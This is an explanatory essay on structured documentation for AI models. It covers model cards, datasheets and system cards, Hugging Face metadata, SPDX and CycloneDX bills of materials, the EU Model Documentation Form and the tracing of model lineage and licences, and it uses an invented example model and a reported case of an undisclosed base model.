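# What structured model documentation can disclose about AI systems

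## What a structured model record is

A structured model record describes an AI model in named fields, each of which accepts a defined kind of value, such as a date, a number, a name from a fixed list, or a link to another record. The developer who trained the model usually writes it. Researchers, regulators, and companies deciding whether to build on the model read it, and software can compare thousands of such records. Most documentation of AI models is still prose, in documents called model cards and system cards. Both kinds of documentation matter because much of what determines a language model's behaviour happens before anyone outside the company can use it, and very little of that is visible in the finished product.

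### How a language model is made

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of how the Allen Institute for AI and several universities trained a family of models of the same name. It describes a first pass, called pretraining, over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each step the training software compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The team then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to teach it to handle long documents. The result is a base model,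 which continues text fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In preference training, developers supply pairs of answers and train the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded under a scoring rule when it succeeds, for example by writing a program that passes its tests. For the larger Olmo 3 model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

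The order of post-training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three families of open models through post-training, which was possible only because the developers had released a copy of the model after each stage. OLMo 2 7B goes through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through reinforcement learning before preference training, then one more alignment stage. A developer who writes only that a model "underwent post-training" leaves out both the stages and their order.

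At release, the developer picks one version and builds a product around it with its own instructions, tools and filters, so one model can become two products. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

Models continue to change after release. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. It published the safety results for that update on October 27, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For a little over three weeks, people were using a model whose published safety results were for an earlier version.

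An outsider who uses a model through a website sees only the text that goes in and comes out. The developer keeps the training data, preference judgements, scoring rules and discarded versions. Downloading the weights helps only a little, because they don't list the material that shaped them. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading public work on reinforcement learning builds on downloadable models whose developers don't reveal the earlier training data, so when a score goes up, researchers can't rule out that the model had already seen the test questions.

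With a closed model, the outsider depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers safety testing at great length, and gives the training data one sentence: the datasets were diverse, and OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. (OpenAI gives somewhat more in a separate form that EU law requires.)

### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

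The model card began as a response to a narrower problem. In the late 2010s researchers kept finding that commercial systems, such as those for analysing faces, failed far more often for some groups of people than for others, and they usually found this out after the systems were in use. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers publish a record of one to two pages with every model they release. It has nine sections:

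- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly calls for test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex. In its sample card for a model that detects smiles, an unusually large share of the older men classed as smiling were not smiling, which an overall average would have hidden.

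In their proposal, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", for instance because the data is proprietary. They also wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

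Datasheets document datasets, much as model cards document models. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics. They wrote questions for a dataset's creators, from why they made it to who will maintain it, and worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. They opposed automating the process because it was partly meant to make the creators stop and think. They also ruled out using datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. A structured record instead uses short, uniform answers, which are easy to compare but also easy to give without much thought.

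A system card also covers the product around the model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a pilot for Instagram's ranking of posts, which involves many models. Meta argued that the same image classifier can be used to remove harmful posts in one system and to recommend posts in another, and that a reader couldn't tell which from a card for the classifier alone. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the name for the long safety and capability reports they publish with new models. Meta also warned that system cards go out of date and suggested time stamps. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log, with six entries in its first month.

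Some form of documentation has since become normal. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) say in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts over two million of them, most with at least some description of their uses and limits. Nearly all of this documentation is written for people to read one page at a time.

### One model, described twice

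Take an invented model, Alder Chat 2.1, from an invented company called Larkfield. Its model card might contain this paragraph:

> Alder Chat 2.1 is Larkfield's most helpful assistant yet. We started from Alder Base 2.0, used the third edition of our Larkfield Dialogues to teach it to hold a conversation, then refined it with 180,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. It fixes 71% of the faulty programs in Mendcode 1.1. We also take security seriously. If one of our models solves more than half the exercises in Intrusion Set 4, we will restrict access to it before release. Alder Chat 2.1 solves 31%.

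Here are the same facts as fields:

```
Name:              Alder Chat
Version:           2.1
Developer:         Larkfield
Base model:        Alder Base 2.0 (link to its record)
Fine-tuning data:  Larkfield Dialogues 3 (link to its record)
Preference data:   180,000 pairs, compared by people
Test result:       Mendcode 1.1: 71%
Test run by:
Threshold:         Intrusion Set 4, above 50%: restrict access before release
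Threshold result:  Intrusion Set 4: 31%
```

The paragraph is more pleasant to read, but records are easier for a program to search and compare. If ten thousand models had records like this one, a firm that needs a model for repairing code could filter out everything below 70% on Mendcode 1.1 and compare the rest. If someone discovered private medical letters in Larkfield Dialogues 3, a program could find every model whose record links to that dataset, and every model built on those, directly or through other models. It could also compare versions 2.0 and 2.1 and list what Larkfield had changed.

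It could also find the empty line. Larkfield never says who ran the Mendcode test, but the paragraph reads as though nothing is missing.

Fields only help with comparison if developers mean the same thing by them. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that AI companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. The invented record therefore includes the benchmark's version, "Mendcode 1.1", and a real record would also need to include the tools and settings.

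Simple software struggles with model cards written in prose, although one could argue that developers might as well keep writing them that way because other software now reads prose perfectly well. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports 947 different section names across the cards it analysed, including 97 for usage information. Liang, Rajani and colleagues studied 32,111 Hugging Face cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024) and had to search for keywords such as "CO2" to establish whether a card had a section on environmental impact.

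Language models do considerably better. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents one tool that rearranges existing cards into a standard template and another that writes new cards from the contents of a model's repository. In a trial of the second tool on 48 models, over half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the others were minor. That seems good enough for a first sorting of many models, but it is harder to accept for a single entry that a buyer or regulator means to rely on. No tool can recover a fact that the developer never wrote down, and filling the empty line in Alder Chat's record with a plausible guess would do harm because the blank was itself informative.

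### Lineage, alignment data and thresholds

Some entries in the invented record need more care than the others, because real models are messier than Alder Chat.

A model's base model and datasets belong to its *training lineage*, the chain of earlier models, datasets and training steps that produced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the lineage of Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational member of the Olmo family. The developers first fine-tuned the base model to reason step by step. They then trained that version on about 2.2 million further examples, some of which came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Finally, they used preference training on about 260,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning. The lineage therefore includes a reasoning model and, through the data, three models from another company, none of which is apparent from the name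 Olmo 3 Instruct.

*Alignment data* consists of the examples, preference judgements, reward rules and written principles that developers use in post-training to shape a model's behaviour. It fits easily into the fields of a structured record. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo team's table, which lists 302,406 fine-tuning examples and 30,248 preference pairs from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a published document, and that crowd workers help improve its models by selecting preferred answers, among other tasks. Unlike the Olmo table, this description does not let a reader work out how much of each kind of data was used.

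An *evaluation threshold* is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer has promised to act. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Models that Anthropic treats as having this ability get extra protections, including filters that run during conversations and stronger security for the weights.

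Part of the evidence is a pair of long virology tasks on which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. Entering 0.80 in the threshold field would be wrong, because the threshold is a description in words. Anthropic weighs the scores along with other evidence and admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold. It applies the protections anyway, as a precaution.

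### Four questions about any entry

People who argue about documentation often confuse four questions: whether a field is filled, whether the entry is true, whether an outsider can check it, and whether anyone can act on it. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

Software can check whether a field is filled, but a filled field may disclose little. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry under "Model dependencies" is "Not applicable". A program would count the field as complete, though an outsider learns almost nothing from it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in the same field that Astra is not a fine-tune of a prior model. Several pages later, under synthetic data, it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources. Both statements can be true, but a program that read only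 the first would record that Astra did not depend on earlier models.

A filled field can also be wrong even when no one intends to deceive. OpenAI published its system card for Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had run the tests with a faulty configuration.

OpenAI found and announced that error. Whether outsiders can find such errors depends on what a developer releases besides the record. Anyone who doubts the Olmo team's figure for pretraining data can download the data and count. For Astra, OpenAI ticked a box for "More than 10 trillion tokens" of text. That may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

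Usefulness is a separate question, and it depends on the reader. François and colleagues write about software that detects images of child abuse, whose buyers often can't learn which kinds of image it misses. With an entry on error rates by type of image, a team could send the types its classifier handles poorly to human reviewers. The biology results for Mythos 5.2 were less useful to readers. They showed that scores had risen and that Anthropic judged its higher threshold for biological weapons uncrossed, but thezvi still had to ask what number would have crossed it. Without an answer, someone who sees a higher score for the next model won't know whether to expect new safeguards.

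## Choosing the format, the fields and the readers

Before writing a record, a developer has to decide who will read it. A company that wants to build a customer-service tool on Alder Chat needs to know what the licence allows and how much text the model accepts at once. A regulator looking into complaints about that tool may want to know where Larkfield got its training data, which Larkfield might disclose to a regulator but not to a competitor. The fields in most existing formats reflect the one kind of reader the format was first designed for.

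### Formats in use

Many people first meet structured documentation in the header of a Hugging Face model card. The card is a text file, and the developer can begin it with a block of fields in YAML, a simple notation that pairs each field's name with its value. A header for Alder Chat might look like this:

```
license: other
license_name: larkfield-licence
license_link: LICENSE
base_model: larkfield/alder-base-2.0
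base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- larkfield/dialogues-3
```

The person who uploads the model types these lines or fills in a form on the site, and many software libraries add some of them automatically. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, visitors can then filter models by licence or dataset and find every model made from a given base model. The relation field usually records whether the model is a finetune, an adapter (a small set of extra weights used with the original model), a quantized version (a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely) or a merge of several models. If the developer leaves the field out, the site infers the value.

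The header works well for finding a model, but less well for learning how its developer made it. The list of datasets doesn't separate pretraining data from fine-tuning data, and the site can link only to datasets that it hosts. If Larkfield kept its 180,000 preference pairs in-house, it would have no identifier to enter for them. The header also has no field for Larkfield's Intrusion Set 4 threshold. It does have fields for test results and the source of each score, but developers can leave them empty.

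Security teams already keep software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one component they can find every product that contains it. Two standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models too.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added sets of fields for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0, released on April 16, 2024 (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025). Named relationships link its records, so a company can describe a model, its datasets and the program that runs it in one connected set. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, counts 76 kinds of relationship in the 3.1 release candidate, up from 59.

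SPDX specifies its fields less strictly than the links between them. Its general field for describing training, *informationAboutTraining*, takes one piece of free text, which may cover the data, algorithms, techniques and metrics. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists this field as optional, along with the fields for limitations, type of model and energy use. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile concern only licences, so a developer can satisfy the profile without disclosing anything about how it trained the model.

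CycloneDX, a format from the software-security organisation OWASP, treats a model as a component with a model card attached. Its "ancestors" property lists what a component derives from. According to the documentation of SBoM, a software library that implements the format, the card covers intended uses and limitations and typically includes training parameters, datasets and performance metrics.

Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, compared both standards with their own list of security fields. They found that SPDX matched the list well on identity and test results, and that CycloneDX hardly matched it. The second finding seems too harsh. Their table shows no counterpart in CycloneDX for a base model or for metrics, but the "ancestors" property and the model card appear to provide for both. Their finding that neither standard has explicit fields for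 compression, adapters or checks for malicious files is better supported.

Software often fills in AI bills of materials. OWASP's generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects what it can from the card, licence and configuration files, and outputs a bill in the CycloneDX format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) used this generator for every model it covered. The method saves a lot of typing, but gaps in the card carry over into the bill. Adoption is low, which *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes to limited awareness and immature tools. It adds that SPDX and CycloneDX are sometimes incompatible, which confuses developers.

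Croissant is a format for describing datasets. It adds a layer of description on top of the files, whatever their layout, so publishers don't have to convert them. They can write the description in a visual editor or generate it with a software library. When version 1.0 came out, Google Research's *Croissant* announcement named three large dataset collections, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML, as supporting the format.

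MLCommons (2026), the consortium that maintains Croissant, added provenance information and usage policies that software can act on in version 1.1. In principle, a program could then block the training of a commercial model on conversations that people agreed to share only for research. Croissant doesn't cover models, so anyone who wants to know which models used a dataset has to check the models' own records.

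These formats mainly describe finished things. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a format for medical imaging that also records the events that produced those things. It uses vocabularies from the web standards body W3C. The main one, PROV, has three basic types: entities (such as a scan), activities (such as anonymising it) and agents (the person or program responsible). DCAT describes the datasets, and ML-Schema describes training and evaluation.

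Kalokyri and colleagues tried the passport in a prostate-cancer project with more than 14,300 patients. The passport can record that a clinic supplied a scan, that a program anonymised it, and that an expert then marked out a region with the help of an AI tool. That tool can have its own passport. The researchers also wanted to record the expert's years of experience, because poor marking makes the model worse.

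Their software runs alongside training and automatically records settings, software versions and final metrics. Developers still enter the risks, ethical concerns and model description by hand. To limit the volume of data, the passport covers only the model the developer finally selects, not the other training runs. When the paper appeared, only project members could get the software, and it did not yet include the planned monitoring of models in use. Developers also have to start the software early, because they can't log events from a training run that is already over.

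The choice between these formats depends mostly on what the readers already use. For an openly released model, the Hugging Face header takes little work and reaches the most people, and Croissant can describe the datasets. A company whose customers already track their software with SPDX or CycloneDX should probably supply a bill of materials in the same format. Recording provenance event by event takes the most work and makes most sense in fields such as medicine, where someone may need to trace a bad result back to a particular scan.

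### How many fields to include

Including every field that anyone might want can make a record impractical to complete. Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory started with such a list, about 60 fields in ten categories, from the layers of the network to plans for monitoring it. When they tried to complete the record for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, many fields required information that Meta had not published or that nobody could verify. Filling in the answers by hand also took too much work to repeat for many models.

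Their replacement, the AI Risk Scanning framework (AIRS), has 41 fields, each labelled "must", "should" or "may". Of the eight compulsory fields, five identify the model and its files, and three deal with safe loading, because some formats for weight files can carry malicious code that runs when a user opens the file. Software can fill in many of the 41 fields by examining the files or running the model.

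This made the record easier to trust but removed most of what the longer version had on training data. AIRS has no field for the data's sources, and the data's end date is optional. That would hardly matter to a security engineer deciding whether a file is safe to open, but AIRS would be little help to anyone tracing which models Larkfield had trained on a faulty dataset. For most purposes it seems better to keep important fields that outsiders can't yet check and label them as unchecked, because people can then hold the developer to a written claim if contrary evidence turns up.

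The Llama trial also produced suggestions that would suit almost any schema. Nathanson and colleagues proposed noting beside each answer where it came from and how confident the person entering it was. They would also explain why each question is there, what a good answer looks like and how the reviewer should use it. They would give developers and deployers separate questions, because a deployer running someone else's model can't describe the model's training data, and the developer can't describe the deployer's servers.

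### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU has gone furthest in matching fields to readers. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, to document them. The EU's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, and its appendix contains the *Model Documentation Form*. Companies that sign the chapter must record all the information listed on the form, but they can use their own layout. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

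Beside each entry are tick boxes for three recipients:

- the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models
- national competent authorities, which supervise AI in each member state
- downstream providers, which build products on the model

Only downstream providers get their entries without asking. The AI Office must request entries and state its legal basis and purpose, and it may request only what is strictly necessary for its work at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. A tick in the AI Office's column therefore means that the company must have the answer ready, though officials may well never read it.

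The completed form isn't public. Signatories have to publish contact details for requests, and the Code merely encourages them to consider publishing some or all of the rest. (The Act separately requires a public summary of the training content.)

The form begins with the provider's name, the model's name and versions, the release dates, and any general-purpose models that the provider modified to make this one. All three recipients get these entries, but only the authorities get evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files.

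The next fields describe the model's properties. All readers get about 20 words on the architecture and ticked boxes for text, images, audio and video. The authorities can also request about 100 words on the design and the reasons for it. Downstream providers and the AI Office can learn the model's maximum input size, but national authorities can't.

The entries on distribution and use are the most practical. Every reader gets the acceptable use policy and about 200 words on the model's uses, in which the provider can list either the uses it intends or those it forbids. Another entry, of up to 300 words, describes the kinds of product the model is and isn't suited to. Only downstream providers get the hardware and software requirements and the integration instructions.

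Downstream providers learn much less about training. The authorities can request about 400 words on its stages and methods and about 200 on why the provider made its main choices, and downstream providers get neither. They do get boxes showing the broad sources of the data, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data, and about 300 words on how the provider cleaned and processed it. Only the authorities can request descriptions of how the provider obtained the data and of any methods it used to detect illegal material or bias.

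The remaining entries are mostly numbers, and here the form also varies the precision for each reader. Suppose Larkfield used 2.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the usual unit for counting a computer's arithmetic, to train Alder Chat. If the AI Office asked, it would get the number to two significant figures. A national authority would get only the order of magnitude, 10²⁵, which would be the same for a model that took half as much computation. A company building on Alder Chat would not get the figure and would struggle to estimate it, because it gets only a range for the number of parameters (the model's weights) and no figure for the amount of training data.

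| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training, testing and validation data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, to one significant figure | Range | Nothing |
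| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

These differences presumably exist to protect trade secrets, since precise figures for compute and data would help a competitor copy the model. Most downstream providers probably lose little by not knowing these figures.

They lose more because developers have to record how much test data they used but have no field for how well the model did. According to Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, evaluations of models with systemic risk go in a separate report to the AI Office. For any model the Code covers, a downstream provider can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and a signatory normally has to answer within 14 days. That right is useful, but a small company may not know which results to ask for.

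Post-training has no field of its own either. Developers describe it in the 400 words on training, and the form's sample answer covers it in one sentence that mentions ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. Larkfield could follow that example without saying who compared its 180,000 pairs of answers or what instructions they had.

### Defining each field

After choosing the fields, a schema's designer has to settle what counts as an answer, starting with the fields' names. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 section names in a fairly small sample of 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. These included 97 names for usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licences. The paper proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields with fixed names, added to existing model cards and system cards. It argues against an entirely new standard because developers already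 face too many standards.

Fixed field names do little good if developers can write anything they like in the fields. Where the possible answers are few and well known, as with common licences or types of input, a fixed list makes records much easier to compare. It also makes evasion a little harder, because a developer who has to tick a box for user data or leave it blank can't answer with a phrase like "diverse sources".

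But fixed lists force cases that fit none of the options into the wrong category, and they go out of date. The EU form's highest range for parameters is "more than 1 trillion", so two models could get the same tick even if one had five times as many parameters as the other. A list can also conflict with a similar list elsewhere. SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* takes its categories from the EU's general product-safety rules, which differ from those in the AI Act, so a reader who knew only the Act could easily misread the entry.

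Free text suits reasons and unusual circumstances, which no list can cover in advance. Hugging Face's licence field is a sensible compromise. The developer picks a common licence from a menu, or enters "other" and adds a name and a link. If many developers enter the same licence under "other", whoever maintains the list can add it.

Links between records need stable identifiers. On the EU form, the developer enters a model's name, such as "Llama 3.1-405B", which people may spell in several ways. A Hugging Face identifier includes the account that published the model, so two companies can both have an "alder-chat" without confusion. But the developer can replace the files behind an identifier. AIRS therefore requires a version number and a hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes even one byte of the file, the code no longer matches.

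Outsiders can't calculate a hash for a model they can use only over the internet. The EU form accepts the web address of the service instead, although the company can put a different model behind the same address. A dated version name is better if the company updates the name whenever it changes the model.

A single record for a whole family of models saves repetition. The EU's Code lets a company write one safety report for several models if readers couldn't understand the risk assessment for one without the others. But readers of a shared record may think a test result for one version applies to all of them. After OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, for example, a family record would have kept showing the old safety results.

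Keeping one record per version avoids this but means more records to maintain. Links can remove much of the repetition. Hugging Face recommends that developers give compressed copies their own pages, link them to the original and note any difference in performance. It also provides a field for linking an old version to its replacement. Larkfield could likewise describe its pretraining data once, in the record for Alder Base 2.0, and give each version of Alder Chat a short record with its own data and test results. It should also keep the old records, because customers may still be using old versions. The EU's Code requires signatories to keep earlier documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

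Finally, the designer has to decide what developers should enter when they have no ordinary answer. The EU form offers only "N/A", and its meaning changes from field to field. Under model dependencies, it means the provider didn't modify an earlier general-purpose model. Under energy, it means the provider couldn't estimate the figure because a supplier of hardware or computing power hadn't given it the information needed. Under intended uses, it can mean that listing uses would be incompatible with the licence. A program that counted these entries would therefore mix facts about the model with gaps in the provider's knowledge.

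Three codes would solve most of this: "not applicable" when the question doesn't arise, "unknown" when the developer doesn't have the answer, and "withheld" when the developer has the answer but won't give it. After their difficulties with Llama, Nathanson and colleagues recommended "Undisclosed by publisher", which is close to "withheld".

An official code for withholding could make the practice respectable, and developers may choose it more often than they would have left a blank. Some will also prefer "unknown" because it sounds more innocent. But withholding is already common, and a code at least lets readers count how often each company does it. In Alder Chat's record, Larkfield would have to replace the blank beside "Test run by" with a name or one of the codes. A buyer who saw "withheld" would know there was an answer to ask for, and one who saw "unknown" might start to question the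 71%.

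## Recording which models a model was built from

Alder Chat's record names a base model and links to a fine-tuning dataset. Each of those has its own record, which may name further models and datasets, and so on back to models that a developer trained from scratch. Together the links form a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or dataset, and each arrow runs from one model or dataset to another that a developer made with it.

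One model can descend from another in four main ways. A developer can fine-tune the older model, merge its weights with those of other models, or compress it. The developer can also train a different model on the older model's answers, and sometimes on the probabilities it gave to each possible token, without copying its weights. This method is usually called distillation, and none of the usual values in Hugging Face's relation field describes it.

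Keeping a separate record for each version also prevents loops in the graph. Suppose Larkfield uses Alder Chat 2.1 to write practice conversations for a new Alder Base 3.0, then builds Alder Chat 3.0 on that base. If the whole Alder Chat family shared a single record, Alder Chat would be its own ancestor. Separate records keep every arrow pointing from an earlier model to a later one, so software can follow the arrows without getting stuck in a loop.

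### Following a fault through the graph

Suppose someone finds private medical letters in Larkfield Dialogues 3. These are the relevant links, all invented:

```
Larkfield Dialogues 3  ->  Alder Chat 2.1          fine-tuning data
Alder Base 2.0         ->  Alder Chat 2.1          fine-tuning
Alder Chat 2.1         ->  Alder Chat 2.1 Compact  compression
Alder Chat 2.1         ->  Hedgerow                merging
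Birch Chat 1           ->  Hedgerow                merging
Alder Chat 2.1         ->  Rowan 1                 training on answers (undeclared)
Rowan 1                ->  Rowan Legal             fine-tuning
Rowan 1                ->  Rowan Mini              compression
```

A program starts at the dataset and follows every arrow forwards. It reaches Alder Chat 2.1 and, from there, the compact copy and Hedgerow, a hobbyist's merge. It does not reach Alder Base 2.0 or Birch Chat 1, because the arrows run from those two models to the affected ones.

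The program finds only three of the six affected models. It misses Rowan 1 because the company behind it trained it on answers from Alder Chat 2.1 and didn't say so. It therefore also misses Rowan Legal and Rowan Mini, even though their developers correctly named Rowan 1 as the base model. A buyer could check Rowan Legal's record, find it complete and accurate, and still not know that the letters might concern them.

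A model found this way may not contain the letters. The compact copy probably retains much of what Alder Chat memorised, whereas Rowan 1 could have learned a letter only if Alder Chat had repeated it in one of the answers. If the records include the kind of link between models, the person dealing with the leak can use it to decide which models to check first.

### How much lineage developers declare

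The largest recent count comes from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a licence audit that collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face as of August 8, 2025. The metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of the models and at least one training dataset for 7.1%.

The 29.6% is a share of all models, including those that have no parent because their developers trained them from random starting weights. Those developers are right to leave the field empty, so the figure is not a disclosure rate. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how many models have a parent, which nobody knows. If 40% of models had one, developers would have declared about three quarters of the parents, but if 90% did, they would have declared only about a third.

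The figure for datasets is closer to a disclosure rate because every trained model learned from some data. But someone who uploads a compressed copy of a model can reasonably leave the field blank and rely on the parent model's record. Jewitt and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that about 14% of models declared their training data, so the number depends on when and how one counts.

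Following the links between models' records can recover some of the information that individual records omit. Jewitt and colleagues kept only models that at least one user had "liked", added those models' ancestors, and accepted a dataset named in the record of a model or any of its ancestors. They could then connect 39,942 of 152,246 models (about 26%) to a dataset. Better documentation of popular models probably explains part of the increase.

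Some declared links also can't be traced to a dataset. The models in this smaller group referred to datasets by 12,514 different names, and the researchers could match only 10,193 of them to a real dataset on the site. Developers often leave out the name of the account that published the dataset. This mistake is easy to make in a free-text field, and a form could catch it.

### Licences along the chain

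The audit by Jewitt and colleagues mainly examined what happens to licences as people build on each other's work. It covered three common licences, MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause, which let people reuse and sell a work freely if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The researchers traced 28,724 chains in which a dataset, a model trained on it and an application using that model all carried one of these licence labels, then searched the files for the text and the notice.

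| | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The applications in the audit came from GitHub, where programmers have long put a file called LICENSE in the main folder. On Hugging Face, people choose a licence from a menu and usually don't add its full text. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is labelled Apache-2.0 but doesn't include the licence text, so the developers of the 907 audited applications that depend on it received no text to pass on.

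Even when a dataset or model was fully documented, the models or applications built from it usually did not include its copyright notice. The researchers found 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model, and in 16 of them the model's files kept the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, 121 kept the model's notice. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the software looked for the exact wording and would have missed rephrased notices.

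The legal consequences are less clear. Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they aren't lawyers, argue that reuse without the text and notices may fall outside the licence, which would leave users with no permission at all. That risk seems remote when a model's own author labelled it "MIT", but more serious when the label came from someone two steps down the chain who had no right to choose it. A structured record should therefore link the licence field to the full text and copyright notice, and include the notices of every ancestor model.

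### Who traces lineage

Both producers and consumers of models struggle to follow these chains. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, July 2026) reports a survey of 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 27.9% of the producers and 31.4% of the consumers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent.

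Producers and consumers both traced lineage partly to comply with the law. Producers also wanted to confirm where a model came from, while consumers cared more about biased data and whether the model worked reliably. Most relied on what others had written. To verify a base model, 60% of producers and 40% of consumers used the platform's metadata, and many turned to academic papers or the developer's reputation. Only 24% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights.

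The obstacles they reported most often were that information was scattered over several sites (54% of producers and 42.1% of consumers) and that creators hadn't documented the base model (40% and 45.3%). About a third of producers and a quarter of consumers also complained that lineage has no standard format, although several of the formats described earlier can record it.

Ajibode and colleagues blame the low rate of tracing on poor documentation rather than lack of interest, but their own figures make that doubtful for consumers. Only 6.3% of consumers named hidden upstream models among their three main worries about reusing a model, compared with 16% of producers. When a parent model turned out to have a flaw, both groups tended to test their own model's behavior instead of working through its dependencies. But consumers put a requirement to disclose dependencies among the three measures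 they thought would help most. Perhaps they would use lineage if it came with the model but don't care enough to reconstruct it.

The survey also asked producers why their documentation was incomplete. Nearly two thirds said that deadlines often or always got in the way, while only about a tenth said that proprietary details of base models did so as often. If these answers are typical, most missing lineage is missing because producers lacked the time to record it, and training software that recorded the base model automatically would recover much of it. But only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers answered, and a company hiding a base model would have had little reason to take part.

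### A hidden base model: Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. VentureBeat reported that the launch announcement didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer identified the base model within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a local server and reading the model identifier in an outgoing request. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

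Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, says that about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different measure, and outsiders can't check either claim. The Decoder also reports that Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks, a company that runs the model for Cursor.

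Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the same month, discloses much more. It names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and gives its size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. Cursor then trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and finally with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

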